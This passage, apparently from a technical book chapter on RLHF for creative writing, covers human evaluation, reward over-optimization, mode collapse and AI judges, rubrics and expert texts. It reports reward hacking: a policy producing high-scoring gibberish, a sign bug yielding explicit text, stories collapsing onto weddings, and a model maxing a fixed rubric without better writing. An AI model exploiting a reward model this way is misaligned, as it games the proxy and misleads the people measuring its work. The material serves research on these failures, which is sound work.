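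As in training, a program should check whatever it can check reliably, and people should judge the rest. Abbas and colleagues asked people only about meaning and literary quality, not about meter or length. Oddi and colleagues used only AI haiku that had the 5-7-5 pattern and a word for the right season, so the students could concentrate on other qualities. But such filtering hides how often a model fails, so the evaluation must also report the share of outputs that passed. Where no reliable program exists, specialists can check the form. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), two scholars found faults in meter that language models acting as judges had overlooked.

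Judges also need to check whether training has made other qualities worse. Ziegler and colleagues' check of 30 summaries is a good example of how to test meaning, because it measured accuracy separately from preference. For fiction, judges could look for contradictions with the preceding passage or characters who appear without introduction.

Readers can notice lost variety, such as the 2019 model's recurring smiles, only by reading many outputs together. Davis compared GPT-3.5's five imitations of T. S. Eliot and noticed that all of them contained the word "city" or "cityscape". Judges should also compare sets of outputs, for example ten continuations from each model. A program can count repeated words, openings and rhyme schemes in a much larger sample.

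A crude baseline is also useful for comparison, like the program that copied the first three sentences. For cheerful fiction, the baseline could add "Everyone smiled" to the pretrained model's continuations. If judges liked these as much as the trained model's continuations, the win rate would be little evidence that the model had learned anything more interesting.

The test needs many texts as well as many readers. Oddi and colleagues had only 12 haiku from each model, and they found that recognition varied greatly from one haiku to the next. With more students, they could have measured the response to those haiku more precisely, but they still would not have known how typical the haiku were of each model's work.

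### Is disagreement noise or taste?

Evaluators can treat disagreement as random error and average it out, or treat it as a difference in taste and model it. As with training labels, averaging reduces only random error. If κ is roughly the correlation between two readers' judgments, the reliability of an average over n readers is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability = nκ / (1 + (n − 1)κ).

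In the test of prompted models, 3 trained writers and 19 general readers judged each pair of excerpts. For writing quality, the reliability of each group's average judgment was about 0.68 for the trained writers and 0.62 for the general readers. The general readers agreed little with one another, but their number nearly made up for it. On average, however, the two groups favored opposite sides. Adding more general readers would have measured their preferences more precisely without moving their average toward the trained writers' verdict. An average across both groups would mostly have reflected how many of each the researchers recruited.

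This favors modeling taste, at least between groups. Within a group, it is harder to tell taste from noise. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, divide preferences into a part that programs can check, a part that people can put into words, a shared part that a model can learn only from examples, and a remainder that combines noise with personal taste. Their method doesn't separate noise from taste, but showing the same readers the same pairs again some weeks later could. Readers who reverse their choices are adding noise, while those who repeat them and still disagree with others probably have different tastes.

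Averaging readers' judgments is usually reasonable for a narrow property, such as whether two words rhyme in a given accent. For overall quality, a developer should decide whose taste matters and report each group's results separately. Modeling each reader would require more judgments per person than most preference datasets contain.

Consistency alone doesn't prove that a preference is a matter of taste. Labelers who always chose copied sentences because they were easy to check would seem to have a strong taste for copying, and a model of their preferences would learn to favor copying too. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers to justify each choice in two or three sentences with evidence from the text. Written reasons take longer to collect, and people don't always know why they prefer something, but these explanations can help researchers notice when people chose an option to finish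 faster.

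## What happens when the reward is wrong or optimized too hard

In the summarization experiments, labelers rewarded copied sentences and the models learned to copy. Training can also fail even when labelers judge well, because a reward model can overrate text that no labeler would choose. The resulting text ranges from gibberish to fluent stories that all end the same way, depending largely on how far training lets the policy move from ordinary language.

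### Gibberish with a high score

The policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained without a KL penalty repeated one string of exclamation marks and stray words, yet its score rose. The classifier that scored it had been trained only to tell positive customer reviews from negative ones, so it had never learned to give a low score to text that no customer would write. Words in the string such as "easily" and "instantly" are probably more common in praise than in complaints, and they seem to have raised the score even outside grammatical sentences.

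A KL penalty makes such a string too expensive. Suppose the reference model would choose each of its 24 tokens one time in 1,000. A policy that always writes the string then pays

β × 24 × log 1,000,

which is about 16.6 at β = 0.1, or twice the string's reward of 8.

The researchers' bonus for varied output was no substitute, because the KL divergence has two parts and the bonus replaces only one of them:

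KL(π, ρ) = (average of −log ρ(y|x)) − H(π).

H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is. Penalizing the KL divergence therefore rewards variety, but it also penalizes text that the reference model would rarely write. The entropy bonus had no such penalty. Its target was 30 nats, which over 24 tokens is about as varied as picking each token at random from three or four options. A policy can reach that target by shuffling a few words of praise, and the printed samples look much like that.

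### A reversed sign

A bug in the same project produced the opposite kind of failure, in which the text stayed fluent but was as bad as possible. While reorganizing their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole of R would also have paid the policy for moving away from the reference model, and the output would have turned into gibberish. But the same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty as well. The paper doesn't write out the resulting formula, but the two reversals of the penalty apparently canceled, so that the policy maximized

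−r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Training pushed the model toward natural-sounding text that labelers would rate as low as possible. The instructions had told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even in response to innocent passages. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

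The KL penalty can't prevent this, because ordinary writing includes plenty of text that nobody wants from the model. Anyone who read a few samples would have caught the mistake at once. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeler stop a training run, as Toyota workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

### Stories that ended at weddings

In Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher Janus repeated an anecdote from Paul Christiano. While Christiano was at OpenAI, a team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the story ended up at a wedding party. The plot usually led there sensibly, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

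This story is secondhand, without published samples or settings, but it has a plausible explanation. A weak predictor of sentiment may be more confident about weddings than about any other happy event. Even a small difference in reward matters because the best policy multiplies each text's original probability by exp(r/β). If a wedding scores 6 and a family reunion scores 5, the wedding gains a factor of 2.7 over the reunion at β = 1 and a factor of 22,000 at β = 0.1. The section break also makes sense because novels are full of them, so jumping to a new scene incurs only a small KL penalty.

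A labeler might have liked any one of these stories, unlike the gibberish. The weddings are a problem only because they keep recurring, as with the smiling characters of 2019.

### Measuring over-optimization

The gibberish and the weddings are both examples of over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after people's opinion of the text has started to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

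The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R = d(a − b × d),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(a − b × log d).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) Roughly, a sets how quickly optimization helps at first, and b sets how quickly the benefit wears off.

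For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n gives a gold score of 0.8 at a KL divergence of 1 nat, 1.25 at 6.25 nats, 0.8 again at 16 nats and 0 at 25 nats. The text at 25 nats is no better than it was at the start, although the small reward model scores it far higher. Setting the slope to zero to find the peak shows that, for any positive a and b, the whole gain under the best-of-n formula disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, it disappears at e², or about 7.4, times the peak.

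Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. That threshold probably depends on the task, since Ziegler and colleagues got good results with 2,500 labels when training for happy text, while Gao and colleagues used a broad mix of instructions. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but it peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

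Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the text and to spoil it, so a limit of 10 nats allows less optimization with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. When the researchers compared the two methods at equal scores from the small reward model, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

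### Why the true reward falls

Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways in which a score stops being reliable once someone optimizes it. The simplest is random error. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The expected true quality of a text with score s is then

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

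If the noise in the score varies as much as the quality does, only half of any apparent gain is real. But the true quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise doesn't make the text worse.

Gao and colleagues mainly blame the decline on text unlike anything in the comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after they become tedious. Similarly, a reward model trained on comparisons of ordinary poems, in which people preferred rhyme, might give its highest score to a poem that rhymes every other word.

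The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of labelers choosing the wrong text, as some did when they preferred copied sentences. Real training has both labeling mistakes and over-optimization, and the true peak may come earlier than a comparison with a gold model suggests.

### Later work on the formulas

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods also over-optimize, even though DPO has no separate reward model. The formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning fit their results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve, when GPT-4's preferences stood in for the true reward. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

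Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the amount of data affects the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. In its simplified model, the average gain in true reward can be at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. While K is the smaller of the two terms, more optimization can help. After that, the data sets the limit, and further optimization risks only exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

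The practical advice is to let the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats.

The researchers tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest reward model they trained on these labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so that experiment doesn't establish the exact form. With larger reward models and clean labels, the square root of log M fit better by a clearer margin. The researchers tested the rule using best-of-n and by reweighting existing samples, but have not yet tested it on human preferences or on a policy in training.

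### Chatbots that rhyme when asked not to

Training can also change what a model writes in situations it wasn't meant to affect. Early versions of ChatGPT could write rhyming verse at length but had trouble writing unrhymed verse.

Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, collected about 5,700 poems from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompts covered 24 forms and styles and about 40 subjects. For comparison, the researchers gathered about 3,700 poems from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets. They then counted quatrains, or four-line stanzas:

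| Source | Poems with at least one quatrain | Share of all stanzas |
|---|---|---|
| Human poets | 18.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.4% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 59.6% |

The different mixtures of forms in the collections explain little of the gap. Ballads, pantoums, common measure and poems labeled as quatrains, which normally use four-line stanzas, make up about 17% of the GPT poems and 9% of the human ones.

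The models could follow some formal instructions. GPT-4's sonnets nearly always had exactly 14 lines, more consistently than the human ones. But when Walsh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a limerick about social commentaries, it wrote five quatrains in rhyming couplets, mostly in iambic meter, which they call the model's "default" mode. Both models also often used "we" and "our" and words such as "heart", "whisper" and "embrace".

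Asking for a different style did not reliably stop models from rhyming. In *Bits of Grass* (2023), researchers asked for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who is famous for unrhymed free verse, and mostly got rhymed quatrains. When they pointed this out and asked for a different structure, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still usually wrote rhymed quatrains. A tendency to rhyme also did not mean that a model could follow a rhyme scheme. In *ByGPT5* (2022), the first ChatGPT tended to put rhymes in arbitrary places when asked for quatrains with particular schemes.

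Every week for about a year, Gwern Branwen asked ChatGPT to write a non-rhyming poem. The poems almost always rhymed, even though ChatGPT could identify the rhyming words when asked. The older davinci-002, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions, wrote an unrhymed poem about pizza on the first try, while GPT-4 rhymed when Branwen gave it the same prompt. One pair of poems is weak evidence, but it fits the other evidence that later training caused the habit. These models are old, however. Branwen found that ChatGPT followed the instruction closer to half the time later in 2024, and current chatbots may well do better.

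### Three explanations for the rhyming

Branwen attributes the model's reliance on familiar rhymes to tokenization and the pressure to earn good ratings. Tokens don't show how words sound, so a model may know many rhyming pairs without being able to tell reliably whether an unfamiliar pair rhymes. The reward model has the same weakness, so a poem made of familiar rhymes is a safe way to get a good score, and training keeps steering the policy back to it.

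Tokenization would explain the stock rhymes better than it would explain the failure to avoid rhyme. Writing free verse takes no special knowledge of sound, and ChatGPT could identify its own rhymes. Branwen also notes in *Generative AI mode collapse* that the style of Claude 2 and 3 seemed less unpleasant. Those models use tokens too, but Anthropic trained them partly on AI feedback. Tokenization therefore can't be the whole cause, although it may make the problem worse.

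A simpler explanation is that raters preferred rhyme. Most people can hear at once whether a poem rhymes, while good free verse is hard to judge, so a hurried labeler may reward the rhyme. Lay readers in the experiment by Lau and colleagues did rely on rhyme to decide which quatrains were human. But labelers should have marked down a rhyming poem when the prompt asked for an unrhymed one. Such requests may have been too rare in the training data to offset the general preference for rhyme. According to Branwen, OpenAI has not explained how its labelers judged poems.

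Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a third explanation, which covers much more than poetry. They argue that people prefer familiar text even when it is no better, and they call this typicality bias. In their model, the reward is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log ρ(y|x).

Here r_true is how good the text really is, and log ρ(y|x) measures how typical it is, since a pretrained model gives familiar text a higher probability. (Their formula also has a noise term that doesn't affect the result.) If α is above zero, people give typical text extra credit. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

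π*(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × exp((r_true(x, y) + α log ρ(y|x)) / β).

Since exp((α/β) × log ρ) is the same as ρ raised to the power α/β, this becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β).

Suppose a rhyming poem and an unrhymed one are equally good, but the pretrained model is four times as likely to write the rhyming one. If α is 0, training leaves the ratio at 4 to 1. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 16 to 1. If α is four times β, the exponent is 5 and the ratio becomes 1,024 to 1. The bias has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature. Better reward modeling doesn't help, because the reward model already predicts people's choices correctly.

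*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers that people had rated equally correct. The raters tended to score the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, each with an error of about 0.07, so the bias is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the paper measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text, so putting 0.57 into the exponent would exaggerate the effect. The answers also weren't poems, and a familiar answer may be more helpful for good reasons, such as being easier to read.

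Typicality bias explains why a request for "a poem" might always produce the most common kind. It doesn't easily explain why a model would rhyme when explicitly asked not to, because the rhyming poem should then have a much lower true reward. None of the three explanations is complete, but they are compatible.

A reward model scores each text separately, so a rhymed quatrain's score doesn't fall when the last hundred poems were also rhymed quatrains. The repetition would soon bother someone who reads the poems every week, though it might never bother someone who asks for one a year.

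### Whether RLHF is to blame

Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, and many first attributed it to RLHF. Janus's post, originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 repeatedly gave nearly the same answer to questions with many possible answers. Janus then learned that OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI had used a different method with the same human feedback data. That method turned out to be supervised fine-tuning on examples written by people and on top-rated model outputs.

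*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found more collapse in text-davinci-002, which was not trained with RLHF, than in the later OpenAI model that was. In some cases, the RLHF model's output was more varied than the pretrained model's. But a commenter on the post who had read samples considered the RLHF model the least varied of all. Supervised training on top-rated outputs can plausibly reduce variety too, since it also teaches the model to write only what raters liked.

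Research in 2026 has not settled which training stage reduces variety the most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work that found supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, got answers that all meant the same thing. That isn't always a fault, because many factual questions have one right answer. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a study that found supervised fine-tuning was a major source of lost variety. The difference may depend more on the training data than on the method.

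*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that David Mimno and a colleague, Hamilton, traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in the later training data of one open model. A model's habits can also spread to other companies' models. Branwen points out that many developers train on text from ChatGPT, so a model may pick up ChatGPT's style without any RLHF of its own.

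### Stopping earlier

The simplest remedy for over-optimization is to stop training before the gold score peaks. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It raised the small reward model's score at a given KL divergence, but not the gold score. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. The finding doesn't contradict the 2019 result, because the policy trained without a penalty there wasn't stopped early either.

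A developer can't find the peak from the reward model's score, but can save copies of the policy at several KL divergences and have people compare them. This takes far fewer judgments than training does.

### Collecting fresh labels

New comparisons of the current policy's text let the reward model learn about its latest tricks. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a developer divides training into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each:

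R = d(a − b × log d + b × log k).

The gain over a single round is b × d × log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 to log k, while going from four to five adds only 0.22, so later rounds help less. This prediction assumes a and b stay the same in every round, which can't hold indefinitely because the reward would then grow forever. Still, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later experiments with the same general result, in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimization but helped less with each round.

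In the 2019 project, fresh labels helped with summaries but made no clear difference to style. Labelers preferred summaries from the model trained with fresh labels to those from one trained without them 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news. But the model trained with fresh labels was also the one that copied whole sentences. New labels correct the reward model's mistakes about what labelers prefer, but not the labelers' own mistakes.

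### Rewarding variety

A developer can also reward variety. *PRISM* (2026) lists several recent methods that reward rare outcomes, reward differences in wording or meaning, or encourage the policy to try things it has seldom tried.

Another option is to change the penalty. The usual one, KL(π, ρ), penalizes the policy for writing what the reference model wouldn't, but penalizes it only slightly for dropping something the reference model sometimes writes. If a tenth of the reference model's poems are free verse and the policy stops writing free verse but is otherwise unchanged, the penalty is only log(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats. The reverse divergence, KL(ρ, π), would be infinite. Penalties of this kind are called mass-covering because they force the policy to give some probability to everything the reference model might write.

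A reward for variety can fail like any other reward, as the 2019 entropy bonus did. It may also reward the wrong differences. A program that compares meanings would score ten poems on ten subjects as varied, even if all of them were rhymed quatrains. A rhyme checker that lowers the reward when a poem rhymes against instructions would probably work better for that habit.

### Asking for several answers at once

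Users can recover some variety without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that tells the same coffee joke five times in a row, but gives five different jokes when asked for five with their probabilities. They argue that this happens because the most likely answer to a request for one joke is the same each time, whereas the most likely answer to a request for several is a varied list.

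In tests on creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary prompts and raised people's ratings by 25.7%. It recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's variety, which suggests that later training hid more of the variety than it destroyed. More capable models benefited more.

The probabilities in *Verbalized Sampling* may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared that paper's original prompt with a simple request for all the answers at once, using questions that have many valid answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, the simple request covered 92.8% of the valid ones and the *Verbalized Sampling* prompt covered 77.6%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from asking for a list, but the test used simple questions with short answers, so the result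 may not carry over to poems.

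## Model judges, rubrics and expert texts in place of human comparisons

Human comparisons are slow to collect, noisy and limited by the labelers' skill, so developers have tried replacing some or all of them with other language models' judgments, written criteria or texts by expert authors. Each substitute needs a network that can distinguish good writing from writing that is merely correct, and most reward models do this badly.

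### Reward models without the easy cues

Reward models get about 95% of the objective tasks in RewardBench right. In many of these tasks, one of the two answers is wrong, is unsafe or ignores the request. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) present WritingPreferenceBench, a test with 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts meant to differ only in style and originality.

Two writing instructors drafted tasks in 51 categories, from poems to advertising copy, and 20 language models each wrote five responses to every task. Automatic screening removed the roughly 15% of responses that had bad grammar, contained factual errors or ignored the prompt. Annotators with eight hours of training then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant good enough to publish. Two responses became a pair if at least two of three annotators favored the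 same one, their scores differed by at least a point, and their lengths didn't differ too much.

| Type of judge | Models tested | Average accuracy | Best result in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that give only a score | 4 | 52.7% | 62.6% |
| Reward models that reason in words first | 3 | about 65% | 81.8% |
| Language models with a prompt but no training as judges | 14 | 53.9% | 68.7% |

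Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors. This is plausible, because the chosen answer in ordinary preference data is often the one with fewer mistakes or more detail. A reward model can fit such data well without learning much about style, and it then has little basis for choosing between texts once those cues are removed.

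The new test also changed the subject matter, the annotators and the difficulty, so the drop from 95% does not measure this effect alone. One of the four score-only models was built to grade mathematics. The paper prints identical English results for that model and another one in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error. The best of the four scored 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, which is clearly above chance because it is more than eight standard errors from 50%. The test also did not fully control for length, since the lengths of the preferred English texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

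The poetry results are based on too little data to use. Accuracy on Chinese poems ranged from 18% to 82% among the score-only models, but those percentages seem to represent two and nine correct answers out of 11.

Reasoning in words may help because the judge has to compare the plots, images and voices of the two texts before choosing between them. But it is not enough by itself: one of the three reasoning reward models scored only 50.3% in Chinese and 56.8% in English, and prompted models that reasoned at length did no better than those that didn't. The paper's abstract gives 81.8% for this type of reward model, which is the English score of the best one.

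### A ceiling near 70%

Some of the errors may be unavoidable, because people want different things. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, collected 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people send a request to two chatbots and pick the better answer. They kept only creative and everyday requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy. Seven reward models predicted the users' choices with average accuracies between 60.0% and 68.7%. On RewardBench 2, where correctness matters more, the same models scored between 59.0% and 84.1%. Models that were much better at recognizing correct answers were thus only slightly better at predicting taste.

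Jia and colleagues argue that the models stayed below 70% because users' tastes differ. Two annotators looked at 50 of the pairs and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them. The team also had GPT-4o read each pair and suggest why somebody might prefer either answer. An algorithm then sorted these reasons into two groups by meaning, and the groups were almost unrelated to which answer had won. For example, some users chose long, detailed answers, while others chose short ones.

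Next, the researchers trained small models that read a stated preference, such as a liking for concise answers, along with the two answers. The 4-billion-parameter model picked the matching answer about 97% of the time, whether or not the user had chosen it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-4o wrote each preference after reading both answers, so the wording may reveal which answer it was written to match. The result shows that a model can match a text to a stated taste, which is easier than predicting an unstated one.

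The researchers connect the 70% ceiling with earlier findings that labelers agree with one another 70–80% of the time. But agreement is not the same as the best possible accuracy. If two people agree on a share a of the pairs, a perfect predictor of the more popular answer would match a randomly chosen person's choice at least a of the time and at most

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

With 70% agreement, the best possible accuracy is between 70% and 82%. It is 70% if people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 82% if every pair divides them in the same proportion. A reward model at 68.7% could therefore be close to the limit or well short of it. Divided taste can't be the main problem on WritingPreferenceBench, because one model reached 81.8% on the English pairs.

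### Reward models that explain their verdicts

An ordinary reward model gives a story a numerical score, while a generative reward model writes an analysis of two stories and then a verdict. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe one they built at the Chinese company Alibaba for a system that continues a story from an outline, character profiles and the plot so far.

Professional screenwriters chose between two continuations in more than 4,000 cases but did not give reasons. To get reasons, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each pair twice. They reversed the order the second time because language models often favor a text based on its position. In about 1,400 cases, Gemini's verdict matched the screenwriter's choice both times. The researchers trained open Qwen models to reproduce Gemini's analysis and verdict in those cases.

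The team then trained the judge with GRPO on the remaining pairs and on further pairs where several commercial models agreed on the better story. The reward was 1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 for one that did not. The team multiplied this reward by 1.5 for high-confidence mistakes and low-confidence correct answers, and by 0.5 for high-confidence correct answers, to focus training on what the judge had not yet learned.

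On 500 new pairs, the judges agreed with screenwriters this often:

| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Score-only (Bradley–Terry) reward model | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.0% |
| Generative reward model, imitation only | 63.1% |
| Generative reward model, after practice | 68.3% |

The standard error is about two points, so the lead over Gemini is convincing, but the score-only model may have done no better than chance. The screenwriters' choices supply the human judgment, but Gemini generated the reasons for those choices, which may not match what the screenwriters had in mind. An appendix describes the practice stage's data as labels that models agreed on, so it is unclear how many human choices that stage used.

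To train the story writer, the team had it produce a group of continuations and picked one at random as a reference. Each of the others received a reward of 1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. Annotators then compared stories from the trained model and its earlier version for 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained model 72.4% of the time and the earlier version 17.5% of the time, and the rest were ties.

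A second comparison tells us more about the judge because only the reward model changed. Annotators preferred stories from the model trained with the generative judge 62.7% of the time over stories from a model trained the same way with the score-only reward model. There is no mention in the account of these tests of hiding which system wrote each story, so they can't be treated as blind.

### Preferences that readers have already expressed

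Readers' online ratings of stories are a free alternative to hiring screenwriters. LitBench, a dataset by Daniel Fein and colleagues, contains 43,827 preference pairs from Reddit and treats upvotes as a sign of quality. Ying and colleagues object that upvotes also depend on popularity and timing. The likes in the tanka project have the same weakness.

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, used readers' reactions for only a small part of a much larger dataset. They trained a reward model called StoryReward on about 100,000 pairs of four kinds:

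- About 6,000 pairs matched two human stories on similar themes. The more widely read one counted as better.
- About 30,000 pairs set a human story against a version that a language model had damaged, for example by changing the ending.
- About 10,000 pairs contained two machine-written continuations. The better one was supposed to be by the model that had seen the author's own continuation.
- In the rest, more than half of the total, another language model chose between two machine-written stories.

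Readers' behavior directly determines only the first group. The second and third groups depend on the assumption that human writing is better. The researchers checked this assumption on 20 examples for each method.

They also built a test of 1,133 story prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, picked the preferred story in 66.3% of cases, and several ordinary reward models scored below 25%. StoryReward reached 75.0% when built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which scored 53.5% without StoryReward's training. Existing models did especially badly when a person wrote the preferred story and machines wrote the other three, so a policy trained on their scores could learn to write less like people.

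These accuracies partly measure agreement with other models. Four language models ranked the machine-written stories, and people checked the ranking or replaced it where the models strongly disagreed. StoryReward may have an advantage here because it was also trained on model judgments.

Xia and colleagues ran a better test with best-of-n sampling. Llama 3.1 wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and human annotators ranked them. Reward models then each selected one story per prompt. StoryReward's selection ranked below another reward model's in fewer than 30% of cases. The rankings came first, so the annotators could not have known which story each reward model would select. But the researchers did not train a policy on StoryReward, and a reward model that chooses well among 16 ordinary stories may still overrate the strange ones that reinforcement learning can produce.

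### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, such as a clear plot or believable characters, that a language model uses to judge a text. Writing one takes far less work than collecting thousands of comparisons, but the model being trained can learn to satisfy the rubric without writing better stories. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observed this with a fixed rubric in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, while scores from an outside judge, GPT-5.2, showed no consistent improvement over the model before this training.

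They tried to prevent this by changing the target during training. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, writes eight stories for a prompt. A frozen copy of the same model compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's score on criterion m, W_m, is the share of the other seven stories it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. When there are k criteria, the reward is

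R = ½ W_k + (W_1 + … + W_{k−1}) / (2(k − 1)).

The newest criterion thus counts for half and the older ones share the other half. A story that beats five of the seven others on the newest criterion, and an average of three on the older ones, gets ½ × 5/7 + ½ × 3/7, or about 0.57.

The interval of 100 steps came from experiments that each trained a policy on one criterion. The policy kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of its stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell, much as the gold score does in over-optimization.

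A model can teach itself in this way only if it judges better than it writes. To check this, Motwani and colleagues had the untrained model write several stories and choose the best. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to one written in a single attempt more than half the time, and did so more often when the model had more stories to choose from.

The method combines two changes, comparing stories instead of scoring them separately and adding criteria gradually. The researchers tested each change alone. These are the win rates against the untrained model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge:

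| | All criteria from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparisons | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain came from the comparisons. The benefit of adding criteria gradually is less certain, because each test used only 40 pairs of stories and the win rate ranged from 73.9% to 81.0% depending on the order of the criteria. Adding criteria gradually did help preserve variety, with the policy keeping 93% of its original entropy, compared with 73% under the fixed rubric.

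Three professional annotators then judged 500 pairs each, with the order of the stories randomized. They preferred the trained model's story to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. This is good evidence that a rubric can improve fiction without human comparisons in training. But the annotators did not judge the fixed-rubric model, so the claim that the new method beats it depends on model judges. The researchers also wrote the criteria by hand, so human judgment still shaped the training.

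The judge also has to make 364 comparisons for every prompt, because eight stories make 28 pairs and each pair is compared on all 13 criteria.

### Learning a rubric from expert texts

A rubric that looks sensible can still give the wrong text a higher score. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from well-written computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 then compared the replacement with the original. They chose the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When they used rubrics that GPT-5.6 had prepared for each section, the replacement scored higher every time. Training on such a judge would move a model away from expert writing.

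The researchers' solution, RL-XAR (reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics), starts from the assumption that the expert's text is better and searches for a rubric that agrees:

1. The current policy writes its own version of a passage by an expert.
2. Following a general set of instructions, a language model writes a rubric for that passage, and a judge uses it to score both versions.
3. Another model looks at the cases where the expert lost and revises the instructions to widen the gap between the expert's average score and the policy's.
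4. After several revisions, the policy trains with GRPO on the resulting rubrics. The process can then start again with the policy's new text.

On papers not used in the search, the gap went from −4.2 to +2.76 points. The first rubrics were checklists of a paper's claims and results, which rewarded sections that crammed in the whole paper. The later rubrics rewarded including only what belongs in the section.

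The human judgment in this method comes from the editors, prize juries and Wikipedia reviewers whose decisions identified the expert texts, and nobody compares texts for it. The researchers used published papers, public-domain books and Wikipedia articles with a high quality rating. For the story rubrics, they chose books by writers such as Pulitzer and Nobel winners, and favored lesser-known works that the models were less likely to have memorized.

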